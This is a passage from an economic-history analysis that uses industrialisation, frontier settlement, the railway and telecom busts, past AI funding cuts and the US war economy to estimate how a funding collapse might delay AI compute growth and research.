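Ventura and Voth go further and argue that the debt sped up industrialisation. Voth also worked on the study of Hoare's Bank, which had a different emphasis. Landowners who did not buy bonds tended to spend their savings on draining or enclosing their fields. Enclosure earned an average of only 0.6% a year after costs between 1600 and 1830, less than government bonds paid. As landowners moved into bonds, they hired fewer labourers. Wages fell, and manufacturers reinvested their larger profits in more machines.

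Their model has one group of nobles and one of manufacturers, with no lending between them. Both invest 90% of their income, but a manufacturer gets three times as much capital from each pound. Manufacturers start with a thousandth of all capital. In every version the government spends 13.2% of output on war, and only the share it borrows differs:

| Government deficit, as a share of output | Change in income after 99 years | Manufacturers' share of capital after 114 years | Years to complete half the transition |
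|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (the historical average) | −15% | 50% | 171 |
| 1.2% | −6.5% | 18% | 196 |
| None | no fall | 7.5% | 225 |

In the simulation with the historical deficit, income falls for about a century before the growth of the new industries outweighs the loss of old investment. The model's result is therefore consistent with Williamson's view that borrowing made the economy poorer over the sixty years that puzzled him. Ventura and Voth acknowledge that actual income probably did not fall, and they call the simulation crude. They think a financial system that moved landowners' savings directly to the mills would have worked better than any amount of debt.

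Government borrowing is unlikely to help AI companies in the same way. The argument works only if savers would not invest in the new technology anyway, and savers in 2026 buy the bonds and shares of AI companies. If more government borrowing raised interest rates and stopped people building houses, electricians might become cheaper for data centres, but the data centres would also pay more for their loans.

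### From mills to data centres

Any shortage of finance in Britain seems to have delayed the invention of new machines much less than their adoption by factories. Useful patents surged in the 1770s and 1780s, while Britain was borrowing heavily for the American War of Independence. Temin found signs of technical progress in a wide range of British industries between 1770 and 1830.

The likely delay was also modest. Britain would have lost about a decade of growth if each pound of debt had displaced a full pound of investment, and three or four years if it had displaced a third of a pound. Clark's evidence suggests the loss could have been smaller still. Growth sped up after the wars ended in 1815, as Williamson's argument implies, but by then the new industries also made up a larger part of the economy, which could also explain the faster growth.

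AI depends more on capital than the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, both for invention and for use. An eighteenth-century inventor could test a spinning machine in a workshop, while an AI researcher may need thousands of chips to test an idea. Putting the technology to use also costs more relative to wages. If an early mill cost £5,000 and a labourer earned £25 a year, the mill cost as much as 200 labourers earned in a year. The 200-megawatt data centre described earlier costs $8.2 billion, or the yearly pay of nearly 140,000 people at $60,000 each.

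A small AI company can rent chips by the hour, much as a small spinner could rent a room in someone else's mill, but the companies that pay for the data centers now spend more than their own cash flow can cover. The cotton industry grew slowly enough to fund its expansion from profits, which AI companies could do only if they expanded much more slowly than they did in 2026.

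## The settlement of new land in the nineteenth century

Many farms in the American West, like British cotton mills, paid for their growth largely out of their own profits. Settlement is a useful comparison for AI because its main raw material, land, seemed unlimited. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that "an area of free land" and the settlers' advance into it explained American development, as Packard recalls in *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941). If there was always more land, the speed of settlement depended on people, tools, transport and credit.

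The land was free only because the government took it from the people who lived there, by law and by force. *Individual Level and Farm Level Homesteading Characteristics* (Hauck, 2023) describes how the US government opened Kansas to settlers in 1854, even though it acknowledged that it legally owned little or none of the land. Many Native nations lived there, including some that the same government had moved from the East. Hauck also cites the economist Douglas Allen, who argues that giving land to settlers reduced the cost of defending territory.

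This history complicates Zimmermann's view that knowledge creates resources, because institutions also helped determine what counted as a resource, and for whom. The prairie already fed people who knew how to live on it. It became property that farmers could buy, sell or mortgage once surveyors had divided it into squares and courts would enforce the new owners' deeds.

### What it cost to start a farm

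In 1796 a buyer of government land had to buy at least 640 acres at $2 an acre, or $1,280. Congress reduced the smallest possible purchase to $100 in 1820 and $50 in 1832, according to Michigan State University's *Settlement of the New Frontier*. A farmhand in Ohio earned $5 to $15 a month plus board, so he could earn $50, the price of 40 acres, in three to ten months. After 1832, most of the cost of a farm was for things other than the land.

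William Oliver, who spent eight months in Illinois, published a list of these costs in 1843. The middle column below uses his prices, reproduced in *Costs of Starting a Farm in Illinois in 1843*, for a settler who hires people to do the work. The last column illustrates what a poorer family might spend if it cut its own timber, built its own cabin and began with 20 acres. Its cost of building materials and its food allowance of 600 pounds of pork and 40 bushels of wheat are assumptions.

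| | Hired work, 80 acres at once | Family work, 20 acres at first |
|---|---|---|
| Land, 80 acres | $100 | $100 |
| Fencing | $288 | own labour |
| Breaking the sod | $200 | $50 |
| Buildings | $440 | $50 |
| Oxen, wagon, plough and tools | $158 | $158 |
| Seed corn | $6 | $2 |
| A year's food | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $1,242 | $410 |

In 1844 a farmer in New York State put a hired labourer's yearly wage at $120, according to OpenValley's *rates to hired labor*. At that wage, the first farm cost about ten years' pay and the second about three and a half.

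The economic historian Clarence Danhof thought the cost was higher still. In 1941 he published 31 estimates from farm journals of the 1850s, which averaged over $2,000, not counting the journey. Critics of Turner used such figures to argue that poor workers from eastern cities could not have become western farmers. But the journal writers may have had a comfortable farm in mind. Ferrie (1997) also notes in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* that many labourers saved substantial sums and that a newcomer could rent a farm.

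Renting greatly reduced the cost of starting a farm. *Farm Tenancy in the Antebellum North* (Yang 1992) compares tenants with owners in a sample from the 1860 census. In the Midwest, the average tenant had $347 worth of tools and livestock, while the average owner had $536 worth and a farm worth $2,649. Many tenants seem to have later become owners, since 20% of northern farmers under 30 were tenants but only 5% of those in their fifties were. The same pattern could arise if unsuccessful tenants gave up farming.

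Ferrie traced 4,938 men from the 1850 census to the 1860 one. Labourers from towns of at least 10,000 people were slightly more likely than others to move to the frontier, which is unexpected given Danhof's figures. However, the sample included only 24 such men. Men who moved to the frontier gained more wealth than those who stayed behind.

A family without capital mostly spent time instead of money. Splitting the 10,000 rails in Oliver's budget would save $100 but take one man about a hundred days, if he could split a hundred a day. If the family in the last column adds 15 acres a year, it farms all 80 acres in its fifth season, four years after a neighbour who could pay for everything at once.

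### Why free land still needed capital

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres to settlers who paid a small fee, lived on the land, built a house and farmed for five years. The National Park Service reports about 4 million claims and says more than half of the claimants succeeded. Hauck, however, says that settlers abandoned or "commuted" more than half of all homesteads, where commuting meant paying for the land to receive the deed early. Both statements can be true if the Park Service counts commuted claims as successes.

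On the Great Plains, mostly poor settlers obtained deeds to nearly a million homesteads between the 1860s and the 1920s, according to University of Nebraska Press' *Excerpt* (2024), which introduces a history by Richard Edwards. But at the government price of $1.25 an acre, free land saved a settler only $200. Cronon points out in *469 farms and markets* that homesteaders still needed equipment, seed and livestock, and that many went into debt or bankruptcy because they could not afford them.

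Free land could also make borrowing harder. Under Canada's similar scheme, homesteaders could not mortgage their land before receiving the deed, according to *The Cost of Farm-Making in Early Manitoba* (Owen, 1989). They therefore had no collateral to offer a bank in the years when they most needed a loan.

Owen studied Almon James Cotton, a successful wheat farmer who in 1903 drew up a four-year plan for relatives. He would provide the land, but they would still need $1,154 in the first year, mostly for animals and equipment:

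| End of year | Balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$1,054 |
| 2 | −$1,066 |
| 3 | −$809 |
| 4 | +$689 |

The plan assumed average harvests, stable prices and an unsecured loan at 7% interest. His relatives turned it down. Cotton himself had started with nearly $1,000 and harvested more per acre than his neighbours in most years, but still took five years to have cash to spare. Other historians of the Canadian prairies put the minimum at about $300, which is close to the average value of a tenant's tools and livestock in Yang's sample.

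People with more capital got more land. Cleveland Review of Books' *Revisiting an Origin Story* (2019) cites Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo's *Homesteading the Plains* for the figure that about two-thirds of new farms in the western states between 1863 and 1900 began as homesteads. But homesteads supplied only a third of the new farmland, according to a calculation reproduced in Far Outliers' *Better Statistics on Homesteading* (2023). If all the new land had gone to new farms, the other new farms would have been about four times as large as the homesteads on average.

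Farther east, the Homestead Act came too late to matter much. Gates's *History of Public Land Law Development* (1968) counted 330,252 new farms in nine states during the 1860s but only 97,969 homestead claims. Illinois and Indiana gained 87,000 farms but had only nine claims between them, because the government had already sold nearly all its land there.

### Money made on the spot

Settlers managed without outside money in several ways. Some squatted on government land and farmed it before they bought it, which worked like an interest-free loan. Others exchanged grain for a blacksmith's work, or kept accounts with a shopkeeper and settled them after the harvest. Children did much of the work. The McLean County Museum of History's *1822 to 1852* describes an Illinois couple with 530 acres and twelve children, at a time when growing 100 bushels of grain took 80 hours of labour.

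Frontier banks could also create money. Before the Civil War, state-chartered banks printed their own notes and promised to exchange them for gold or silver. A bank with $10,000 in coin might lend $30,000 in notes, which worked as long as few holders asked for coin at once. The notes let a farmer who needed a barn hire an idle carpenter, even though the town had no more gold than before.

But a small-town bank could not supply an iron plough by printing notes. The foundry might be hundreds of miles away, and it had little use for notes that nobody nearby would accept. Local notes therefore helped most with work that local people could do using local materials. In 1837 Michigan tested how far local banking could go with a law that let almost anyone open a bank. Some of the new banks moved the same chest of coins from town to town, just ahead of the inspectors. Most of the new banks failed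 within about two years.

In the Illinois county that the museum describes, banks rarely lent money to buy farmland, so a buyer needed cash. Local credit could still help indirectly, because a farmer had more cash for the land office if a shopkeeper waited for payment.

### The land boom and the Panic of 1837

Early settlers had a good chance of becoming rich. In *Economic and Geographic Mobility on the Farming Frontier* (1989), Galenson and Pope found that wealth in one Iowa county grew much faster than the national average between 1850 and 1870, and that early arrivals were wealthier than later ones. Hauck found that farmers in eastern Kansas resold land for which the government had charged at most $1.25 an acre. They got about $7 an acre on average, including fences and other improvements, though about a fifth of the farmers lost money.

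The hope of such gains, together with easy credit, drove the boom of the 1830s. The federal government sold under 5 million acres in 1834 and about 20 million in 1836. In July 1836 President Andrew Jackson ordered land offices to accept only gold and silver from most buyers, which made local banknotes much less useful for buying land. British lenders also cut credit to American merchants, and cotton prices fell. In May 1837 banks across the country stopped exchanging notes for coin. Land sales fell below 4 million acres in 1838 and to little more than 1 million by 1842.

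Crop prices rose and fell with credit. Illinois wheat sold for 50 cents a bushel in 1830, $1.25 in 1837 and 80 cents in 1840. Oliver calculated that his 80-acre farm would earn a profit of $411 over two seasons, after the cost of the land and buildings. At 1837 crop prices the same farm would have earned about $1,640, and at 1830 prices it would have lost about $300. So a settler who borrowed at the top of the boom might fail even if he farmed as well as his neighbour.

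State governments had borrowed too, largely to build canals and railways that would connect farms to markets. After a second crisis in 1839 they could no longer sell their bonds, and by 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida had stopped paying interest. Illinois had begun a canal between Lake Michigan and the Illinois River in 1836. Work stopped in the early 1840s and resumed in 1845, when creditors lent another $1.6 million in return for control of the canal and its land. The canal opened in 1848. The route and the engineering had not changed, so the delay of about three years was due to a lack of finance.

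Settlement as a whole slowed less than land sales did. Buyers had acquired about 37 million acres from 1834 to 1836, enough for over 450,000 farms of 80 acres. Speculators with no plans to farm owned much of this land, so newcomers could buy or rent from them for years afterwards.

The census gives a rough idea of the delay. Illinois had 157,000 inhabitants in 1830, 476,000 in 1840 and 851,000 in 1850. Growth therefore slowed from 11.7% a year in the 1830s to 6% in the 1840s. If the earlier rate had continued, the state would have reached its 1850 population after

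ln(851 / 476) / ln 1.117 ≈ 5.3 years

or nearly five years early. But Illinois gained 319,000 people in the 1830s and 375,000 in the 1840s, so by absolute numbers it didn't slow down at all. The delay could have been anything from nothing to about five years, depending on whether settlement would otherwise have grown by a constant percentage or a constant number.

### Booms financed from London

The historian James Belich thinks the boom of the 1830s was one of about twenty in the American West, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa between the 1810s and the 1920s. In *Replenishing the Earth* (2009) he argues that settlement itself drove these booms. Newcomers needed houses, food, animals and railways before they had much to sell. Money from London or New York paid for imports, and the building work attracted more newcomers. Those who sold supplies got rich, according to a review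 of the book in Australian Book Review.

After ten to fifteen years, investors lost confidence, loans stopped and many firms failed. According to Belich, most settlers turned to large exports of wheat, wool or meat only after this crash. He thinks these exports rescued the economies but had not caused the booms. The Progressive Economics Forum's *Cyclonic Booms, Inevitable Busts, Staples to the Rescue* quotes him on the "pyramid-selling character of booms". But investors may have expected the exports from the start and misjudged only how soon they would come, in which case the booms were less like pyramid schemes than he suggests.

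New Zealand's boom ended in the 1880s. In Australia, many banks closed in 1893 after a boom in land and building around Melbourne. Argentina, outside the English-speaking world that Belich studied, had borrowed heavily in London for railways and public works. In 1890 its difficulties almost bankrupted Barings, a leading London bank, and the following year more migrants left Argentina than arrived. Yet Argentine wheat exports grew several-fold over the next few years. Farmers could use the railways that foreign investors had paid for, even when those investors lost money, and a weaker currency made their wheat more profitable to export.

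The Argentine case suggests that a bust delays new construction more than it delays the use of what is already built. It is hard to estimate a single delay for all these countries, because each had its own droughts, prices and stock of empty land. The Illinois figures support a delay of a few years, and nothing in Belich's pattern suggests that a bust ended settlement in a region that had good soil and a route to market.

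### Rain and distance

Distance limited farming even when land was cheap. Oliver's farmer paid 12.5 cents a bushel to haul wheat 25 to 30 miles, a day's journey. Growing and threshing it cost nearly 20 cents, and it sold for 80. The remaining 60 cents would pay for just under five days of hauling, so wheat grown more than about 130 miles from a market was not worth taking there. A canal or railway could change this within a few years of its completion. *Agricultural Improvements and Access to Rail Transportation* (Atack and Margo, 2009) estimates that railways explain at least a quarter, and possibly two-thirds or more, of the growth in Midwestern cropland during the 1850s.

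Money could do less to overcome a lack of rain. A billion acres of government land were open to homesteaders in 1862, but much of it was mountain or desert, according to the National Archives. On the dry western plains, 160 acres could seldom support a family, and Congress later allowed claims of up to 640 acres. Hauck cites a 2004 study by Hansen and Libecap, which found that the small size of homesteads contributed to the Dust Bowl, the soil erosion of the 1930s. Wells and irrigation helped in some places, so how much low rainfall limited settlement depended partly on capital and know-how.

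After the 1890 census, officials announced that the frontier, defined as a continuous area with fewer than six people per square mile, had disappeared. But settlers kept claiming land, and homesteading peaked in 1913, when they claimed 11 million acres. The later claims tended to be on worse land because earlier settlers had taken the best.

### Growth at an edge

Settlers usually moved into land next to existing farms, where they could reach neighbours, shops and roads. This limits growth in a way that has nothing to do with money. Suppose a settled area is a circle whose edge advances at a constant speed *v*. After *t* years its radius is *vt* and its area is

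A = πv²t²

The area grows by 2πv²t a year. Dividing that by A gives a growth rate of 2/t, so the percentage falls even though the circle gains more land every year. If the edge moves 10 miles a year:

| Year | Radius | Land gained per year | Growth rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 miles | 6,300 square miles | 20% | 4 years |
| 50 | 500 miles | 31,400 square miles | 4% | 21 years |
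| 100 | 1,000 miles | 62,800 square miles | 2% | 41 years |

Exponential growth is different because the whole existing quantity contributes to the increase. A quantity growing at 20% a year doubles every 3.8 years. A settled area growing at that rate from year 10 would exceed all the land on Earth 41 years later.

American farmland grew even more slowly than the circle. It covered 294 million acres in 1850, 407 million in 1860 and 839 million in 1900, according to Winpenny's *With an Eye to Better Outcomes*. It grew by about 11 million acres a year both before and after 1860, so its growth rate fell from 3.3% to 1.8% a year. A straight frontier moving at a constant speed would also add the same area every year. But the figures include land that farmers took up behind the frontier, so the match may be partly coincidence.

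Compute has so far grown more like the exponential case. A profitable data centre in Ohio can help pay for one in Texas, and neither has to be built next to an older one. Developers meet something like an edge when they run out of sites with spare electricity and must wait for new power lines, but they can start building at many such places at once.

This difference affects how serious a pause looks. If a settled circle stops growing for three years just after year 100, it ends up about 6% smaller than it would have been. If a company's compute normally grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, a three-year pause leaves it with less than a tenth of what it would have had. If growth then resumes at the old pace, both are three years behind schedule.

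The comparison with land fails in other ways. A cleared field can remain useful for generations, while AI chips lose most of their value within several years, so a company that stops buying them eventually has less compute. Better algorithms can increase the capability obtained from the same chips much faster than nineteenth-century farmers could raise their yields. Settlers could also expand in small steps with their own labour, but nobody can build a chip factory that way.

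## Railways, fibre and AI research after their funding collapsed

When investors lost confidence in a frontier region, people kept using the railways and fields that the investors had paid for. Earlier funding collapses in other technologies can help us judge what one would do to AI. Britain's railways lost most of their funding after 1847, and American telecommunications networks lost much of theirs after 2000. AI research itself had its funding cut in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

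### British railways after 1847

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, before most of the building had begun. Each company needed Parliament's approval to make landowners sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Investment reached £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3% of GDP. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) uses an estimate of 6.7%. Either figure is roughly three times the share of American GDP that the hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

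Spending peaked two years after share prices partly because investors paid in instalments. They might put down £1 for a £20 share and supply the rest when the company called for it, as Odlyzko explains in *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012). The table uses the figures in his 2010 study:

| Year | Investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue |
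|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1 million |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4 million |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7 million |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £15.0 million |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | 10,433 | £26.4 million |

Between 1847 and 1852 yearly railway investment fell by 78%, but the network grew by 86%. Few shareholders still hoped to get rich, but a half-built railway earned nothing. Suppose a line costs £1 million and will earn £20,000 a year after running costs, and its owners have already spent £700,000. The line returns only 2% on its full cost, so nobody would start it now. But spending the remaining £300,000 would return 6.7%, so it is worth finishing.

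Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. In *The Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko finds that the lines usually cost 50% to 100% more and brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Yearly revenue was therefore only 2.5% to 5% of construction costs, before paying for coal or drivers. Railway shares lost 64% of their value between 1845 and the end of 1849.

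An investment can pay off even after share prices crash. Railway shares collapsed after a boom in the mid-1830s, but companies kept building, and investment rose until 1839. Those lines eventually earned investors more than government bonds did. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) uses them as a counterexample to the view that speculative manias always end in loss.

The length of the delay after 1847 depends on which plans you count. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of railway during the mania, on top of the 2,000 that already existed, but companies had built only about 4,000 of the approved miles by the early 1850s. If they had built them all, Britain would have had 10,000 miles by then. It reached that length in 1859, about seven years later.

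Seven years probably overstates what the country lost, because many of the missing lines would have been of little use. Campbell and Turner calculated the shortest route between every pair of stations and then removed one stretch of track at a time. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no alternative rail route. By 1850 only 29% had none, so some new lines duplicated old ones. Districts that got their first station between those years also had far fewer people than districts that already had one.

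The crash also changed how railways raised money. In 1850 ordinary shares paid an average dividend of 1.83%, less than government bonds, according to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (2024). Savers came to distrust these shares but would still buy railway bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. In the 1860s promoters used complicated and sometimes hidden borrowing to fund another boom, which ended in crashes in 1866 and 1867. The network still grew from about 10,000 miles in 1860 to 15,000 in 1870, and to 20,000 by 1914.

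### American fibre after 2000

The American telecommunications boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and turned into a bust in 2000 (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, 2003). Yearly investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, a smaller share than the railways had reached.

The research firm RHK put capital spending by North American carriers with wired networks at $92 billion in 2000 and about $66 billion in 2001. It forecast $53 billion for 2002, according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001). That would be a 42% fall in two years. More than 60 telecom companies failed between 2001 and 2003, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*.

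Carriers had built for traffic that did not exist. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, blames forecasts that internet traffic would double every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days but only eightfold if it doubles every year, so a carrier that believed the forecast would have planned for about 250 times as much traffic as it got.

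Much of the fibre laid was dark, meaning that no light was sent through it. An analyst quoted in Channel Futures' *Wholesale* estimated that only 7% to 10% of the fibre was in use. Some of the surplus was sensible, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it. Better equipment prolonged the surplus by letting each strand carry more. If each strand's capacity had stayed fixed and traffic had doubled every year, the spare strands would have filled up in less than four years.

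By April 2006 companies were putting more of the unused, or dark, fibre into service and the glut was beginning to shrink, according to Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006). Some buyers had bought fibre cheaply, and the network operator Level 3 had just bought the fibre of a rival, ICG. The share of academic institutions with dark-fibre connections to their internet providers also grew between 2005 and 2011, according to Communications of the ACM.

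In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network operators, one participant thought that much of the fibre from around 2000 had never carried traffic because better fibre came on the market. Fibre can last for decades and still become obsolete, but its trenches and ducts remain useful for newer fibre.

The crash probably delayed connections to individual buildings more than it held back traffic between cities. In Seattle, a few hundred feet of fibre from the street to a building could cost $200,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). During the boom, carriers had connected buildings before looking for customers, but they could no longer afford to. An office could therefore wait years for a fast connection despite plenty of unused capacity under its street.

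### AI research after 1973 and 1987

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review AI research. In his report, published the following year, he saw some merit in work on practical automation and computer models of the brain. But he saw little value in the robots and general problem-solving programs that researchers hoped would connect the two.

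His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten moves at each step must consider 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead, and ten billion to plan ten. Programs that worked on toy problems therefore tended to fail on realistic ones.

The council cut its support, and substantial AI research survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale public funding returned about ten years later, in 1983, with the Alvey programme, which was partly a response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

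The field as a whole lost much less, because researchers could move and other countries kept paying. Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the best-known neural network researchers, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh during these years and then found work in the United States. American funding also became less generous in the 1970s, but companies filled some of the gaps. IBM kept funding speech recognition research, and its statistical methods later became standard.

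The second collapse began in the market for AI products. In the early 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for a programming language that AI researchers favoured. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less money. Many customers were also finding large collections of rules hard to maintain. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its support for AI soon afterwards.

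The makers of Lisp machines went out of business because computing had become cheaper. Cheaper workstations helped researchers, so the companies' failure is poor evidence that AI researchers ran short of computing power.

Slow hardware did hold the field back, as a rough calculation shows. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a photo-labelling contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which two graphics chips completed in less than a week. The fastest computers of the mid-1980s could perform about two billion operations a second, so one would have needed about eight years. Fifty might have done it in two months, but they would have cost more than $500 million, and nobody knew then that the method would work.

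By 2002 several hundred ordinary personal computers had about as much combined speed as AlexNet's two chips, so a determined laboratory could perhaps have trained something similar. The field still needed a set of more than a million labelled photographs, some improvements in training methods, and people who thought the attempt worthwhile. More funding might have supplied these a few years sooner. Before the 1990s, slow hardware and weak methods seem to have slowed progress more than the funding cuts did, and the weak methods were one reason for the cuts.

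These influences are hard to separate, since researchers with more money might have found better methods. But people who bought office computers and video games paid for most of the progress in chips, so AI researchers got better hardware even when their own grants shrank.

### If AI investment fell now

AI spending could also keep rising for a while after share prices fell, because companies have already signed leases and contracts to buy chips. But a chip order is easier to cut short than a railway, because an unfinished railway may be useless, whereas a company that receives only half the chips it ordered can still do about half the work.

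The equipment also loses its value much sooner. Suppose AI companies own a stock of chips with a computing power of 100. They lose 20 a year because chips fail or become too old to be worth running, and they buy 60. After a year they have 140. Smaller purchases have these effects:

| Fall in purchases | Purchases | Stock after one year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 140 | +40% |
| 42%, as RHK estimated for telecoms | 35 | 115 | +15% |
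| Half | 30 | 110 | +10% |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 95 | −5% |
| 78%, as for the railways | 13 | 93 | −7% |

The railways and telecom carriers took several years to cut their spending this far, so the shock in the table is more sudden than the one either industry suffered.

If purchases stay at the lower level, the effect grows over time. With a loss of one-fifth of the stock each year, the stock *S* changes according to

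S<sub>next year</sub> = 0.8 × S<sub>this year</sub> + purchases

If purchases stay at 30 a year, the companies' stock of computing power grows by 10%, then 7%, then 5%, and approaches a ceiling of 150. After three years it reaches 124, whereas growth at the earlier rate of 40% a year would have taken it to 274. At that rate it would have reached 124 in about eight months, so the slowdown has delayed the companies by more than two years.

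That is probably too pessimistic for a halving of spending, because each dollar would buy more computing power over time. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, then after about two years half the budget would buy as much computing power as the full budget did at the start. Chipmakers and memory makers with large profit margins could also cut prices when orders fell.

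Companies would also have less reason to throw away old chips. Most of the yearly loss happens because newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so old chips stay worth running for longer when few newer ones arrive. If the yearly loss fell from 20% of the stock to 10%, the stock would grow by 5% after a three-quarters cut in purchases, instead of shrinking by 5%.

In the 1980s, office workers and gamers paid for progress in advanced chips, but AI companies now pay for a large part of it. If chipmakers lost their biggest customers, they would have less money to develop new generations and less reason to build fabs. An AI bust could therefore slow the growth in compute per dollar that would otherwise soften its effects.

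A finished data centre with a power connection is the nearest thing in AI to dark fibre. Without its computing equipment, the 200-megawatt campus described earlier costs $2.6 billion, about a third of the total. Most of that is for buildings and power, which last much longer than chips. A company that bought such a site from a bankrupt owner could fill it with new chips as soon as it could pay for them, without waiting years for a grid connection. Recovery might then be faster than the original build-out.

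### Whether research would slow

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their spending on larger models if revenue disappoints. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, which has been about fivefold a year, would then "slow substantially", and further gains would depend more on better algorithms. The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed and considers plausible. In one, AI capabilities hardly improve after 2025, and a large drop in investment is one of several possible causes.

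A fall in investment would reduce some uses of compute more than others. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing and that the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Even $10 billion is little more than 1% of what the five hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026, so a rich company could protect its most important run by cutting elsewhere. The cuts might fall on experiments, which use most of the compute at AI companies, or on serving customers. Independent laboratories would have fewer choices because they have no other business to fund them.

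According to one argument from October 2025, a burst AI bubble would be evidence that human-level AI was far away. On this view, investors were paying for productivity gains that had not appeared, and larger models were becoming less worthwhile. Each tenfold increase in compute brought less improvement and was harder to pay for, and developers were running out of text to train on. Deals in which AI companies and their suppliers paid each other also made real customer demand harder to measure.

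A critic of this argument distinguished between investment as funding for research and investment as a sign of what investors think AI will achieve. A collapse in funding would slow progress directly, especially if progress depends on ever larger models. But a crash would be only weak evidence about what AI will achieve, because share prices can also fall over a crisis in Taiwan, export controls or one disappointing product. Anyone who treats a crash as evidence that advanced AI is further away should also have treated the boom as evidence that it was near.

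The first side replied that the boom had done little for fundamental research. Most of the money went into data centres and products, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton had remarked that basic research in general was hard to fund. If that was right, a bust would take little away from such work. It might even help, if less competition between companies made people and chips available. But the cuts after 1973 offer little support for this hope, since Lighthill had criticised exploratory work in particular.

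The critic answered that large laboratories publish a great deal of basic research. Estimates also suggest that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, although many of these were on language models that it could soon sell. The distinction between basic and commercial research matters more if the next important advance needs a different approach than if it comes from improving language models.

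Since that exchange, AI revenue has grown quickly, above all at Anthropic, so the claim that customers get nothing useful from AI is much harder to defend. Growing revenue doesn't rule out a bust, though. Railway revenue rose every year from 1845 to 1852, but too slowly to justify what investors had paid.

How much of any later slowdown to blame on lost funding would also depend on what caused the bust. If interest rates rose or lenders panicked while models were still improving, the loss of funding would cause most of the slowdown that followed. If investors left because larger models had stopped getting better, progress would have slowed before the funding fell, as it had in parts of AI research before 1973.

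## The American war economy, 1942–1945

The railway and telecom booms ended when private investors stopped paying. A government at war can keep paying when investors won't, so the American war economy shows what happens when money stops being the limit. Time magazine reported a claim by Stuart Chase, an American writer on economics, that a country could buy a war "to the limit of the nation's manpower, machine-hours and materials". Keynes said much the same in Britain in 1942. American planners ran into that limit on labor, machines and materials within a year.

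### How the country paid

By the end of 1942 the war was taking 40% of American output, Time reported. The figure came from Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, the agency that directed industry. Taxes covered a little under half of the government's wartime spending, and it borrowed most of the rest by selling bonds to households, companies and banks. The Federal Reserve also bought some bonds with newly created money, and kept interest rates low throughout the war.

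More money and fewer things to buy would normally drive up prices. In October 1942 the government therefore froze most wages at their 15 September level and put ceilings on nearly all food prices, according to the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942). The government also rationed petrol, shoes and meat. People who couldn't spend all their wages saved more, and many bought war bonds.

To help supply the war, factories stopped making cars, refrigerators and washing machines for civilians, Time reported. Yet Nelson said that consumers got more goods and services in 1942 than in any earlier year except 1941. The country could make weapons and still supply consumers because it had so many idle workers. Unemployment fell from nearly 16% of the labour force in the year to June 1940 to 7% in the year to June 1942, and to just over 1% by 1944. Nelson warned that 1943 would be harder because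 there was no slack left.

### The feasibility dispute

Three economists had foreseen the limit. Robert Nathan chaired the War Production Board's planning committee, Simon Kuznets ran its research section, and Stacy May was the board's chief statistician. Marginal Revolution's *Keep from All Thoughtful Men* (2012) describes a book by Jim Lacey, a retired army officer, in which the three are the heroes.

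Kuznets had helped develop the measurement of national income, which was still new. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001), he and Nathan used it to show that the first war plans were infeasible. They estimated how many more people could work, how much the country could then produce, and how much of that could go to the war without cutting living standards too far. They also compared the military's orders with the supply of labour and raw materials.

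Nathan presented an early version in February 1942, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). The last row of the table follows from the others:

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $105–110 billion | $125 billion |
| Feasible munitions and war construction | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Military pay and food | $7 billion | $10 billion |
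| Left for everything else | $58–63 billion | $55 billion |

The schedules for 1942 had already reached $47 billion. When the board added up what the services wanted that January, the total was about $60 billion, according to the official history *Full Tide of War*. Industry produced about 10% more than the economists had thought possible, but still far less than $60 billion.

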